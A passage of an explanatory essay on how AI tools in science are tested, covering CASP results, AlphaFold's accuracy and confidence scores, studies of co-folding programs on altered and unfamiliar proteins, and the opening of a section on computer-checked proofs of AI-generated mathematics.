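If the last residue were 30 Å out of place instead of 10, the GDT score would still be 65, but the average squared error would be much larger. GDT therefore gives credit to a model that is mostly right but has one badly misplaced section.

Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. Random models score about 20, and models with the right overall shape score about 50. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct.

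CASP's design prevents researchers from fooling themselves in several ways. They can't adjust a method until it reproduces the answer, because they don't have the answer. The organisers choose the proteins, so researchers can't pick ones that suit their method. The assessors choose the measures, so researchers can't invent one afterwards that favours their results. CASP also publishes every model, including the unsuccessful ones. In *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Moult told Scientific American that DeepMind had wanted a clean test that would "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves" whether they had succeeded.

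CASP targets are not a random sample of proteins. They exclude proteins that have no stable shape or that no laboratory can measure, but they also favour difficult cases. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a randomly chosen new structure is on average easier to predict than most CASP targets.

### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 in 2020

AlphaFold 2's median GDT was 92.4. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 scored above 70 on 87 of 92 domains and above 90 on 58. A domain is a compact part of a protein, and small proteins have only one. The assessors ranked groups by how many standard deviations they scored above the average on each target, summed over all targets. AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0 and the next group 90.8.

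AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on targets that resembled no known structure. The best models of such proteins scored around 40 before 2018 and about 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold took part. AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets, while the best model from any other group scored below 60. Other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets, according to the organisers' overview of the round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

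The organisers judged about two-thirds of the best models to be as accurate as experiment. They used a GDT of 90 as the threshold, because the best models of easy targets had levelled off there in earlier rounds. Lupas and colleagues put the threshold at 95. AlphaFold 2's median falls between the two, so the choice of threshold affects the claim that it matched experiment but not its lead over the other groups.

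DeepMind competed in the category that allows human intervention. Jumper and colleagues say they submitted almost all predictions without intervening, but they stepped in for a few targets and improved the program during the contest. CASP14 therefore tested AlphaFold together with the people running it, as the poker match did with Libratus.

### When the experiment may be wrong

In earlier rounds of CASP, when a predicted structure differed from the experimental one, people could usually assume the prediction was wrong. After CASP14 they had to check, because the error could be in the experimental structure.

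The clearest case was a CASP14 target studied by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), in which researchers measure approximate distances between atoms and then calculate a structure that fits them. The target had a very low GDT, but the best predicted structures fitted the measurements better than the official experimental structure did. Researchers could use the raw data to settle this disagreement because nobody had used them to make the predictions.

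Other explanations are plausible but harder to confirm. X-ray crystallography measures proteins packed in a crystal, where neighbouring copies can push parts of a protein out of their usual shape. In seven proteins, one assessor examined 105 residues where the best models differed from experiment and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that the models were probably closer to the protein's natural shape there. The count of 64 would be more convincing if it were compared with the share of correctly predicted residues that were also close to a neighbouring copy.

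Agreement was also lower where the experimental data were less detailed. But most proteins with poor data were also hard to predict, so the organisers could not tell which factor lowered the agreement. Even when a program is usually right, blaming the experiment for a disagreement requires some evidence in each case besides the program's reputation.

### Solving a structure that had resisted for a decade

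Grishin's remark about cheating led to a further test. Lupas's group had X-ray data on a protein from a microbe's membrane but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. Since nobody knew the structure, group 427 could not have obtained it in advance.

The structure was hard to solve because X-ray detectors record the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, the wave's position in its cycle. Researchers can estimate the missing phases from a model, but only if it closely resembles the real protein. Lupas's group solved the structure easily with AlphaFold 2's models, which scored about 80. The next-best models, which scored about 55, had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use.

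Researchers later tried the same method on other CASP14 targets. *Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp* cites a study in which AlphaFold 2's models were good enough to solve 31 of 34 structures. The enzyme in the title was a new case, and researchers had been unable to solve its structure using those of related proteins. The 34 were easier in one respect, because others had already solved them from good enough data.

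### How AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy

Along with each structure, AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This score estimates the residue's result on another accuracy measure, the local distance difference test (lDDT), which compares the residue's distances to nearby residues in the experimental structure with the same distances in the predicted one. lDDT is the average of the percentages of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. AlphaFold learned to estimate its lDDT during training, by predicting structures that were already known.

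DeepMind checked the scores on about 10,800 protein chains whose structures appeared after it had collected its training data. On average, the true accuracy was one or two points below the predicted accuracy. The correlation between them was 0.76, so the scores were informative, but the prediction for an individual chain could be considerably more or less accurate than its score indicated.

The confidence scores had already proved useful during CASP14. One target was an enzyme of 2,180 residues, which the organisers also released in nine pieces. DeepMind's first predictions for some pieces had low confidence. Searching the databases with the whole sequence turned up more relatives for those pieces than searching with each piece separately, so the team used the results to predict the pieces again. The table shows five of these pieces. DeepMind could see only the confidence scores at the time.

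| Piece | pLDDT, first attempt | GDT, first attempt | pLDDT, second attempt | GDT, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1043 | 37.5 | 16.6 | 79.7 | 76.2 |
| T1033 | 54.7 | 44.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| T1040 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| T1039 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 89.3 | 78.9 |
| T1042 | 79.7 | 62.1 | 81.5 | 69.9 |
| Average of all nine | 72.2 | 67.4 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

The two pieces with the lowest confidence were also the least accurate, and the second attempt greatly improved both. The middle of the range was less reliable. AlphaFold was more confident about T1042 than about T1039, but its model of T1042 was much worse. (pLDDT predicts lDDT rather than GDT, so the two columns need not match exactly.)

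On the second attempt, confidence rose for all nine pieces, but GDT rose for only six and fell by less than a point for the other three. Anyone who keeps trying until the confidence score is high can end up with a score that overstates accuracy. Jumper and colleagues worried about this when they predicted a coronavirus protein with an experimental version of AlphaFold that might have been biased towards high confidence. Before relying on its scores, they checked that higher confidence still went with higher accuracy on five other viral proteins.

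AlphaFold's confidence can also help judge structural models that it didn't make. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* tested this on the models that automatic servers had submitted to CASP14, and found that AlphaFold picked out good models better than any method entered in CASP14 for that purpose.

A system can be good at predicting structures without being good at judging its own predictions. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that write their own code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could use databases, but they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

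### Confidence in how the parts fit together

lDDT compares only nearby residues, so a predicted structure can score well even if two correctly shaped domains are in the wrong positions relative to each other. To help detect this, AlphaFold provides a second estimate, predicted aligned error. For every pair of residues, it gives the expected error, in ångströms, in one residue's position when the predicted and true structures are aligned at the other.

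Suppose a protein has two domains, A and B, joined by a flexible section. When the predicted and true structures are aligned on a residue in A, the expected error might be 2 Å for the rest of A and 20 Å for everything in B. A biologist could use the shape of each domain but should ignore their predicted arrangement.

Even a reliable score of 0.7 for an interface between two proteins doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a 70% chance of being good. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert such scores into probabilities with a correction fitted afterwards. The correction essentially looks up how often past predictions with similar scores were good, while ensuring that a higher score never gives a lower probability.

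A program is easier to use safely if it reports low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a program gets 100 out of 1,000 protein regions wrong, and reports low confidence for 90 of those and for 90 of the correct ones. A biologist who sets aside the 180 low-confidence regions is left with 820, of which only 10 are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 1.2%, but the biologist has to discard 90 correct predictions or test them in the laboratory. KataGo did not report low confidence during the ring attack.

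*AlphaFold two years on* reports that both major crystallography software suites can convert pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, into an estimate of how uncertain each atom's position is. But the benefit depends on the score being low where the predicted structure is wrong, which is less dependable for altered sequences and bound molecules than for ordinary single proteins.

### CASP15 and CASP16: what remained difficult

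DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but the most successful groups all built on AlphaFold 2. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2023), found that these groups did substantially better than AlphaFold 2 with its standard settings. They generated many more candidate structures and chose the related sequences more carefully, which raised GDT by 10% or more for about a third of the targets. DeepMind ran the targets privately and came close to the best groups. A biologist using the standard settings would not necessarily have got the accuracy that the contest results suggested.

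The worst result in CASP15 was for an aphid protein. It belongs to a fast-evolving family whose sequences were available only on a specialised website, so most programs had almost no related sequences to work from.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 110 groups at CASP16 in 2024.

| Task | Result at CASP16 |
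|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT of the best models above 90 |
| Contacts between proteins in a complex | Median score of the best models about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | Most successful group did poorly on 3 of 8 |
| RNA with no related known structure | Almost all models poor |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's models accurate to roughly 1 Å |
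| Strength of binding | About 71% of pairs in the right order |
| Proteins and other molecules with several shapes | Accurate models of previously unknown shapes for 1 of 10 |

Predicting the structures of single proteins was close to a solved problem. Nobody reached a GDT of 90 on 21 proteins or parts of proteins, but only three of these came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues. Experimental error now makes further progress hard to measure, because a better model may not match an imperfect experimental structure any more closely. In three cases, an assessor used the models to suggest improvements to the experimental structures.

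Scores rose between CASP15 and CASP16, but the targets may have become easier. To check this, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* used ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2, because it had changed little between the rounds. On a stricter version of GDT, the top score rose from 71.6 to 77.4, while ColabFold's rose from 64.7 to 72.2. Since ColabFold's score rose by more than the top score, easier targets could account for the whole increase.

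Neural networks predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, probably because there are far fewer known RNA structures to train on. AlphaFold 3 beat every participating group at placing small molecules, but many of the targets had close relatives among the known structures. The binding-strength figure comes from a rank correlation of 0.42, and random guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. Giving the groups the experimental structures did not improve their predictions of binding strength, so inaccurate structures were not the main obstacle.

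AlphaFold 2's confidence scores still worked well for single proteins. The organisers gave groups about 8,000 AlphaFold models of each target and asked them to find the best ones. The model with the highest pLDDT typically scored about 2 lDDT points below the best one available, while models chosen by the best independent methods scored about 5 points below it. Confidence estimates for the interfaces between proteins were less well developed.

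### First results from CASP17

CASP17 concentrated on areas where neural networks had done badly, including antibodies, RNA and proteins with several shapes. The first results came out around the time of its conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported on 30 November that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects from the models they produce.

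*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) relies on information from the Tianjin centre and gives rankings but no accuracy scores. The team's first place in antibody complexes could therefore mean that it predicted most of them well, or that it failed slightly less often than everyone else.

### Who pays for the test

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded CASP for many years. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2023 financial year and an end date of 31 May 2025. The health news site STAT reported that Google DeepMind, whose programs CASP assesses, helped fund CASP with a gift in 2025. CASP's website lists John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, on its scientific advisory board for CASP17.

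This conflict of interest is milder than IBM's in the 1997 chess match. A donor to CASP does not have the unpublished structures, and anyone can recalculate the scores once CASP publishes the models. A donor could more easily influence which kinds of target CASP includes, or whether it continues. CASP17's choice of categories shows no sign of favouritism, since the organisers deliberately picked tasks that AlphaFold and similar programs had failed at.

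Google DeepMind may also have less at stake now. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the company had dissolved its AlphaFold team and that Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic.

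## AlphaFold beyond the contest: where its predictions and confidence scores fail

AlphaFold's CASP results show that it predicts the structures of natural proteins accurately, but not how it does so. It may have learned the physics that holds a protein together, such as which atoms attract each other and how much room they need, or it may have learned to recognise which known structures a new sequence resembles. For a natural protein with many relatives, both methods usually give the same answer, so even a perfect CASP score would not show which one AlphaFold uses. Researchers can test this by changing a protein so that it still resembles its relatives but should no longer behave like them.

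The difference matters in drug development, where chemists want predictions for new molecules and unfamiliar proteins. Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding programs predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecule bound to it, which can suggest where and how a drug attaches. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is the best known.

### Filling a pocket with the wrong atoms

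*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, on binding pockets altered so that a molecule should no longer fit or stick.

The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. With the natural sequence, AlphaFold 3 placed ATP with an error of 0.2 Å, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the least accurate of the models tested, had an error of 2.2 Å. The error is a root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average over the molecule's atoms, and researchers usually count anything below 2 Å as correct.

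The researchers then replaced the 11 residues whose side chains (the parts in which the 20 amino acids differ) came within 3.5 Å of ATP. They did this in three ways and ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in each pocket.

| Pocket | Effect of the change | Simulated chance that ATP is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | none | 61% |
| All 11 residues replaced by glycine | removes the side chains, including positive charges that hold ATP | 42% |
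| All 11 replaced by phenylalanine | fills the pocket with bulky, water-repelling rings | 0% |
| Each replaced by a dissimilar amino acid | changes the pocket's shape and chemistry | 0% |

All four programs left ATP in the glycine pocket. This was hardly a mistake, because ATP was still there 42% of the time in the simulations. The programs failed much more clearly on the phenylalanine pocket. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The other two programs shifted ATP but still favoured the old site. With the dissimilar amino acids, all four put ATP where it had been originally.

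The programs had been trained on structures of CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme bound to a drug-like molecule in a structure that none of the programs had been trained on. Three of the four still placed the molecule in almost the same position. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had placed it wrongly even in the natural pocket.

The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. Whichever way they altered the pocket, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed in the same position. Nobody simulated these complexes, and the CDK2 result suggests that some of the glycine pockets could still bind their molecules.

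The programs responded better to some changes in the molecule itself. Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket as they added more. Chai-1 moved it out after the first, which the researchers describe as the expected response. But in their own simulations, glucose with one methyl group had an 81% chance of staying bound, compared with 91% for ordinary glucose and 6% for glucose with two groups. Chai-1 therefore seems to have moved the glucose out too early.

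Another test replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket once it had three such groups, while the other programs' predictions hardly changed. In Jacobs (2025), *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Lill says the models "only recognize patterns that they have seen before". The partial shifts in two models' predictions suggest this is slightly overstated.

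### The reviewers' objections

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called these programs' failure to recognise artificial non-binders "perhaps unsurprising", because the programs were designed for proteins and molecules known to bind each other.

Another reviewer noted that confidence fell from above 90 for the natural complexes to below 90 for the altered ones, so a careful user would have had a warning. Masters and colleagues answered that a threshold of 90 would reject almost everything. In the 285 natural complexes, AlphaFold 3 placed about 80% of the molecules correctly, but fewer than 5% had an average confidence above 90. Lowering the threshold to 80 did not solve the problem either. Among complexes scoring above 80, AlphaFold 3 put the molecule in its original position in 78% of those with natural pockets and still did so in 42–52% of those with altered ones.

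The same reviewer asked for experimental evidence that the changes prevented binding. The researchers had none, and relied on their simulations of a few systems. They also tried two faster physics-based methods, which did no better than the co-folding programs. One of these methods calculated that ATP would bind more strongly in the phenylalanine pocket than in the natural one. Physics-based methods can therefore also fail this kind of test, although the longer simulations passed it.

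### Replacing 40% of a protein

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 detects damage to the protein as a whole. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*. The researchers replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in each of 200 proteins. They chose disruptive replacements, such as a large residue that attracts water in place of a small one that repels it, and concentrated them near the middle of the sequence.

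They compared each new prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original protein using the TM-score, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 usually means that two structures have the same fold. Even with 40% of the residues replaced, predictions for single-chain proteins kept the same fold on average. Deleting 10% of the residues, which should do even more damage, also left most single-chain predictions with the same fold.

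The study calls this "invariance", although the predictions did change. One of its examples of a preserved fold has a TM-score of 0.568, which allows large differences in detail. The contacts between chains were much more sensitive. With 20% of residues replaced, about half of the predicted interfaces no longer matched the originals.

Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so their real shapes are unknown. Natural proteins can share a fold even when most of their residues differ, but evolution has eliminated the changes that would have destroyed it. Feldman and colleagues chose changes that evolution would probably have eliminated, and they think it highly unlikely that so many of the proteins would have kept their folds.

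One likely cause is AlphaFold 3's reliance on related sequences. Masters and colleagues point out that a database search with an altered sequence will often return the same relatives as the original, so much of the program's input stays the same. *AlphaInterp*, a 2026 study of AlphaFold 3's internal activations, supports this explanation and describes the program as "a very sensitive fold recognition algorithm". The program stayed accurate when the researchers badly degraded the set of relatives, but its accuracy collapsed when they removed the set.

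Reliance on related sequences can't be the whole explanation, because Chai-1 still placed ATP in the altered pockets without using them. ESMFold, which doesn't use them either, changed its predictions sooner than AlphaFold 3 in Feldman and colleagues' tests. But ESMFold is less accurate on ordinary proteins, and a changed prediction isn't necessarily right.

AlphaFold can also be too sensitive. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) describes a search for small, biologically plausible changes to a sequence that produce a very different predicted structure. A program that barely responds to most damaging changes can still respond strongly to a few chosen for that purpose. KataGo's weakness was similar in that ordinary games rarely exposed it.

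### Choosing the best of five predictions

AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly as Feldman and colleagues deliberately damaged more of each protein by replacing its residues. The average ranking score, which runs up to 1, was 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%. Users commonly treat scores above 0.6 as high confidence, so the average prediction still qualified with 20% replaced, but not with 40%.

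AlphaFold users normally generate five predictions and keep the one with the highest confidence score. In the study's most quoted result on confidence, from 100 unaltered proteins unlike those in the training data, the top-scoring prediction was the most accurate of the five only about 25% of the time for AlphaFold 3 and at most 35% for AlphaFold 2. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time.

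When five predictions of a protein are nearly identical, choosing the wrong one loses little accuracy. The average loss in TM-score was only 0.01 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.02 for AlphaFold 2, though in a few cases it was as much as 0.17. The confidence scores were better at showing which proteins AlphaFold 3 had predicted well, with a correlation between score and accuracy of 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes. A biologist can therefore learn more from comparing scores between proteins than from comparing the scores of five predictions of the same protein.

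Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 gave higher confidence scores to proteins whose structures resembled something in its training data (a correlation of 0.39). They take this as evidence that confidence partly measures familiarity. But if AlphaFold 3 is more accurate on familiar structures, a good confidence score should be higher for them. To show that familiarity inflates the score, researchers would have to compare familiar and unfamiliar proteins that AlphaFold 3 predicted equally well.

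### Proteins with two shapes

Some natural proteins switch between two folds, often in response to changes in the cell. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) reviews how AlphaFold handles them. These proteins are a good test of whether AlphaFold has memorised structures, because both folds are real but the training data may contain only one.

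Porter's group generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The programs succeeded for only 35% of the fold-switching proteins that had probably been in their training data. AlphaFold 2 also tended to give lower confidence scores to predictions that matched the alternative shape, so a user who kept only the high-scoring ones would have discarded correct predictions.

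The group's paper, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, gives the example of RfaH, a protein with a section that can form either helices or flat sheets. AlphaFold 2 predicted helices, even though the evolutionary information from related sequences pointed to sheets at every step of the prediction. The researchers attribute this to a structure it had memorised. The training data had few examples of proteins that switch shape. Chemistry World reports that OpenFold, a similar program, learned from over 130,000 proteins, very few of which have more than one shape.

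Feldman and colleagues included 15 fold-switching proteins in their study and altered the regions that earlier experiments had linked to switching. Up to the 40% level, the predictions stayed close to the original, with an average TM-score of 0.63. This is weaker evidence than the RfaH example because the alterations were still artificial and, where only part of a protein switches, a score for the whole chain can stay above 0.5.

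### Accuracy and distance from the training data

Natural complexes can also show how much co-folding depends on familiarity. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 complexes that researchers had published after the training data of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a fourth program, Protenix, ended in September 2021. For each complex they found the most similar one in the training data and calculated

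similarity = share of the pocket in common × overlap between the two molecules' positions

If two complexes share 90% of the pocket and their molecules overlap by 60%, the similarity is 54%.

All four programs became less accurate as similarity fell. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* describes the decline in an earlier version of the study as almost linear. A docking program, which searches for where a molecule best fits a given protein structure, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes when it had the correct shape of the pocket, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder.

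Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the molecule's position from the most similar known complex, with small adjustments. On familiar complexes, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3, so high scores on them don't show that a program has learned how molecules bind. Copying is not a practical alternative, though, because the comparison used the best of 25 attempts from each method and assumed that someone could pick the right complex to copy.

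Standard tests contain mostly familiar complexes. In PoseBusters, a common benchmark for co-folding, 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50%, even though the benchmark was meant to contain new structures. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on almost two more years of data. The extra data made more of the test complexes familiar but did not noticeably improve the model's results on the unfamiliar ones.

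Adding physical rules did not solve the problem either. In about 23% of the predictions, the molecule was too close to the protein. A version of Boltz-1 that steers away from such errors removed most of them, but it placed no more molecules correctly, since a molecule can be in the wrong place without breaking any physical law.

### New molecules for a viral protein

The best evidence in favour of co-folding comes from Mac1, a part of a coronavirus protein that researchers hope to block with drugs. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) compared the programs' predictions with their own unpublished structures of molecules bound to Mac1. They had measured 551 structures and used the 489 that were clear enough.

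| Program | Molecules placed within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (physics-based docking) | 40% |

The co-folding programs beat DOCK3.7 even though they received only the protein's sequence and DOCK3.7 received a measured structure. A reviewer objected that DOCK3.7 had used only one of dozens of available Mac1 structures, and that docking results depend heavily on this choice. In their reply, published with the reviews of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, the researchers say they wanted to compare the methods under reasonable conditions, not to find the best settings for docking, so the 40% does not show the best that docking could do.

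Kim and colleagues found no meaningful link between AlphaFold 3's accuracy and how closely a molecule's chemical structure resembled those in its training data. Škrinjar and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict this, measured something different. They had found that comparing chemical structures misses molecules that differ in structure but sit in a pocket in nearly the same way. The Mac1 pocket was also not new to the model, because up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier molecules were in public databases before the training cutoff. The test shows that co-folding can place new molecules in a well-studied pocket, which is useful because chemists often spend months varying molecules for a single protein.

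AlphaFold 3 often got the molecule right but the protein wrong. In 19 of the measured structures, part of the protein's backbone was twisted, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the twist in four. In 20 others, a loop had swung open, and AlphaFold 3 never predicted the opening. The researchers call this "somewhat unsettling" in their reply to the reviewers. They suspect that the programs have learned common patterns of attachment rather than the physics of the whole complex.

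### Telling binders from non-binders

All the Mac1 molecules were known to bind, but early in drug discovery, chemists have to find out which of many candidates bind at all. Kim and colleagues tested the scores on this task with candidates from three earlier searches, in which other researchers had chosen molecules by docking and then measured whether they bound. The table shows how often each score would rank a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. Guessing would give 50%.

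| Protein | Binders among those tested | Docking score | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted binding strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 201 of 506 | 78.8% | 56.1% | 83.8% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 247 of 1,293 | 76.5% | 60.5% | 68.1% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 205 of 541 | about 71% | 46.4% | about 71% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score predicted binding little better than guessing, and slightly worse than guessing for the dopamine receptor. Its developers did not design the score for this purpose. Boltz-2, which has a separate component for predicting binding, did about as well as docking overall, but docking is roughly 10,000 times faster.

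Kim and colleagues think the comparison favours docking, because docking was used to select the candidates. The selection could also have put docking at a disadvantage, since the list contains many non-binders that docking had scored too highly. The searches deliberately included some candidates with mediocre and poor docking scores, which reduces both problems.

AlphaFold 3's confidence scores give some information about whether a molecule binds. *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand induced domain motion* (2026) tested the model on enzymes that change shape when the right molecule binds. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same movement when given molecules that do not bind, but with lower confidence in the molecule's position.

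### Are artificial inputs an unfair test?

Someone could reply to the mutation studies that AlphaFold doesn't need to handle a pocket filled with phenylalanine. A tool that works on the proteins people study is useful even if it makes absurd predictions for proteins that could not exist.

This defence of AlphaFold holds for predicting the main shape of a stable natural protein, which CASP tested directly, and for placing a molecule known to bind in a well-studied pocket, as with Mac1. Feldman and colleagues themselves call AlphaFold 3 remarkably accurate for stable natural proteins.

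The defence fails when the user wants to know what the change does. A doctor may want to know whether a mutation stops a drug from binding, and a program that tends to leave the drug in place however the pocket is altered can't be used to find out. Screening for drugs raises the same problem, because most candidates don't bind.

It also fails for some natural proteins, including fold-switching proteins and those in Škrinjar and colleagues' unfamiliar complexes. Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca studied 16 other natural proteins that each have a main pocket and a second binding site elsewhere. When patwalters repeated the test with Boltz-1, the program placed most of the main-pocket molecules correctly, but it usually misplaced the second-site molecules by more than 10 Å. Nittinger's team found that programs often put those molecules in the main pocket. The correct structures had probably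 been in the training data, but examples of the main pocket were far more common.

Protein design is a harder case to judge. Designers generate new sequences by computer and use AlphaFold 2 to discard those that it predicts will not fold as intended. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the computational biologist Carlos Outeiral says this raised the success rate of designed proteins roughly tenfold. Designed proteins have no evolutionary relatives, so he thinks AlphaFold must have learned something about which structures are stable.

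But AlphaFold 2 is a lenient test of whether a designed protein will fold. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* altered 10% of the residues in computer-designed sequences. AlphaFold 2, run without related sequences, still passed nearly 60% of them, compared with about 10% of similarly altered natural sequences. It can help designers choose which proteins to make first, but they still have to make a protein to find out whether it folds.

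Newer programs may do better on unfamiliar complexes. IsoDDE, from DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest ones, according to couteiral. The company has released few details, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain comes from a better method or from private data.

### Using predictions as hypotheses

Structural biologists mostly treat a prediction as a proposal to test. The crystallographer Tom Terwilliger and colleagues argued in 2023 that AlphaFold's predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them. AlphaFold 2 has also widened the range of proteins that structural biologists choose to study, according to research by Hill and Stein described by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project. One reason is that its predictions can serve as starting models for experiments, as they did for Lupas's group.

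In drug discovery, patwalters uses co-folding in much the same way. Many laboratory tests can show that a molecule binds, but few apart from X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy can show exactly where. A chemist can mutate a residue at the site a co-folding prediction suggests and see whether binding weakens, which would support the prediction without a full structure.

Masters and colleagues recommend starting with checks that take less computation. A user can look for overlapping atoms and badly matched charges, and repeat the prediction with different random starting points or small changes to the input. If the result passes, a physical simulation can test it more strictly before anyone relies on it. For altered proteins, Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold and, when there are only a few mutations, consulting programs trained on measurements of protein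 stability.

Agreement between co-folding programs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the programs can share errors. In the Mac1 study, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 tended to make errors on the same molecules, and the sizes of their errors had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and DOCK3.7. Agreement with a docking program therefore supports an AlphaFold 3 prediction more strongly than agreement with Chai-1 does, even though docking is less accurate on its own.

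## Mathematics and physics in 2026: proof checkers and faulty answer keys

Experiments can test a predicted protein structure but not a mathematical proof, so mathematicians have traditionally relied on other experts to read proofs. In 2026, general AI models, which handle many kinds of task, began to produce proofs faster than experts could read them. On 6 October, the AI company OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

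### How a computer checks a proof

An ordinary proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, breaks every line of the argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. OpenAI and many mathematicians write formal proofs in a programming language called Lean.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might have these steps:

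1. The first number is even, so it equals 2m for some whole number m.
2. The second number is even, so it equals 2n for some whole number n.
3. Their sum is therefore 2m + 2n.
4. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
5. The sum is twice a whole number, so it is even.

Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a definition, a basic rule or a theorem it has already checked. If step 4 said 2(m + n + 1), Lean would reject the proof, because the distributive law doesn't give that result. A research proof may need millions of steps, but Lean checks them the same way.

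The checker can be much simpler than the system that found the proof, because recognising a valid proof doesn't make it easy to find one. A program that could recognise a good chess move could find one by checking every legal move. This wouldn't work for proofs, because ten options at each of 100 steps would give 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to try however quickly a computer checked each one.

### Accepting a proof before understanding it

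The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says roughly that waves can't stay extremely focused for long, so at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than at its peak. 杨 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction.

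OpenAI had the proof on 18 October 2026 and a Lean version the next day, and published both on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said OpenAI had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Lean had already confirmed that the steps were valid, so the experts could focus on what the proof meant and why it worked.

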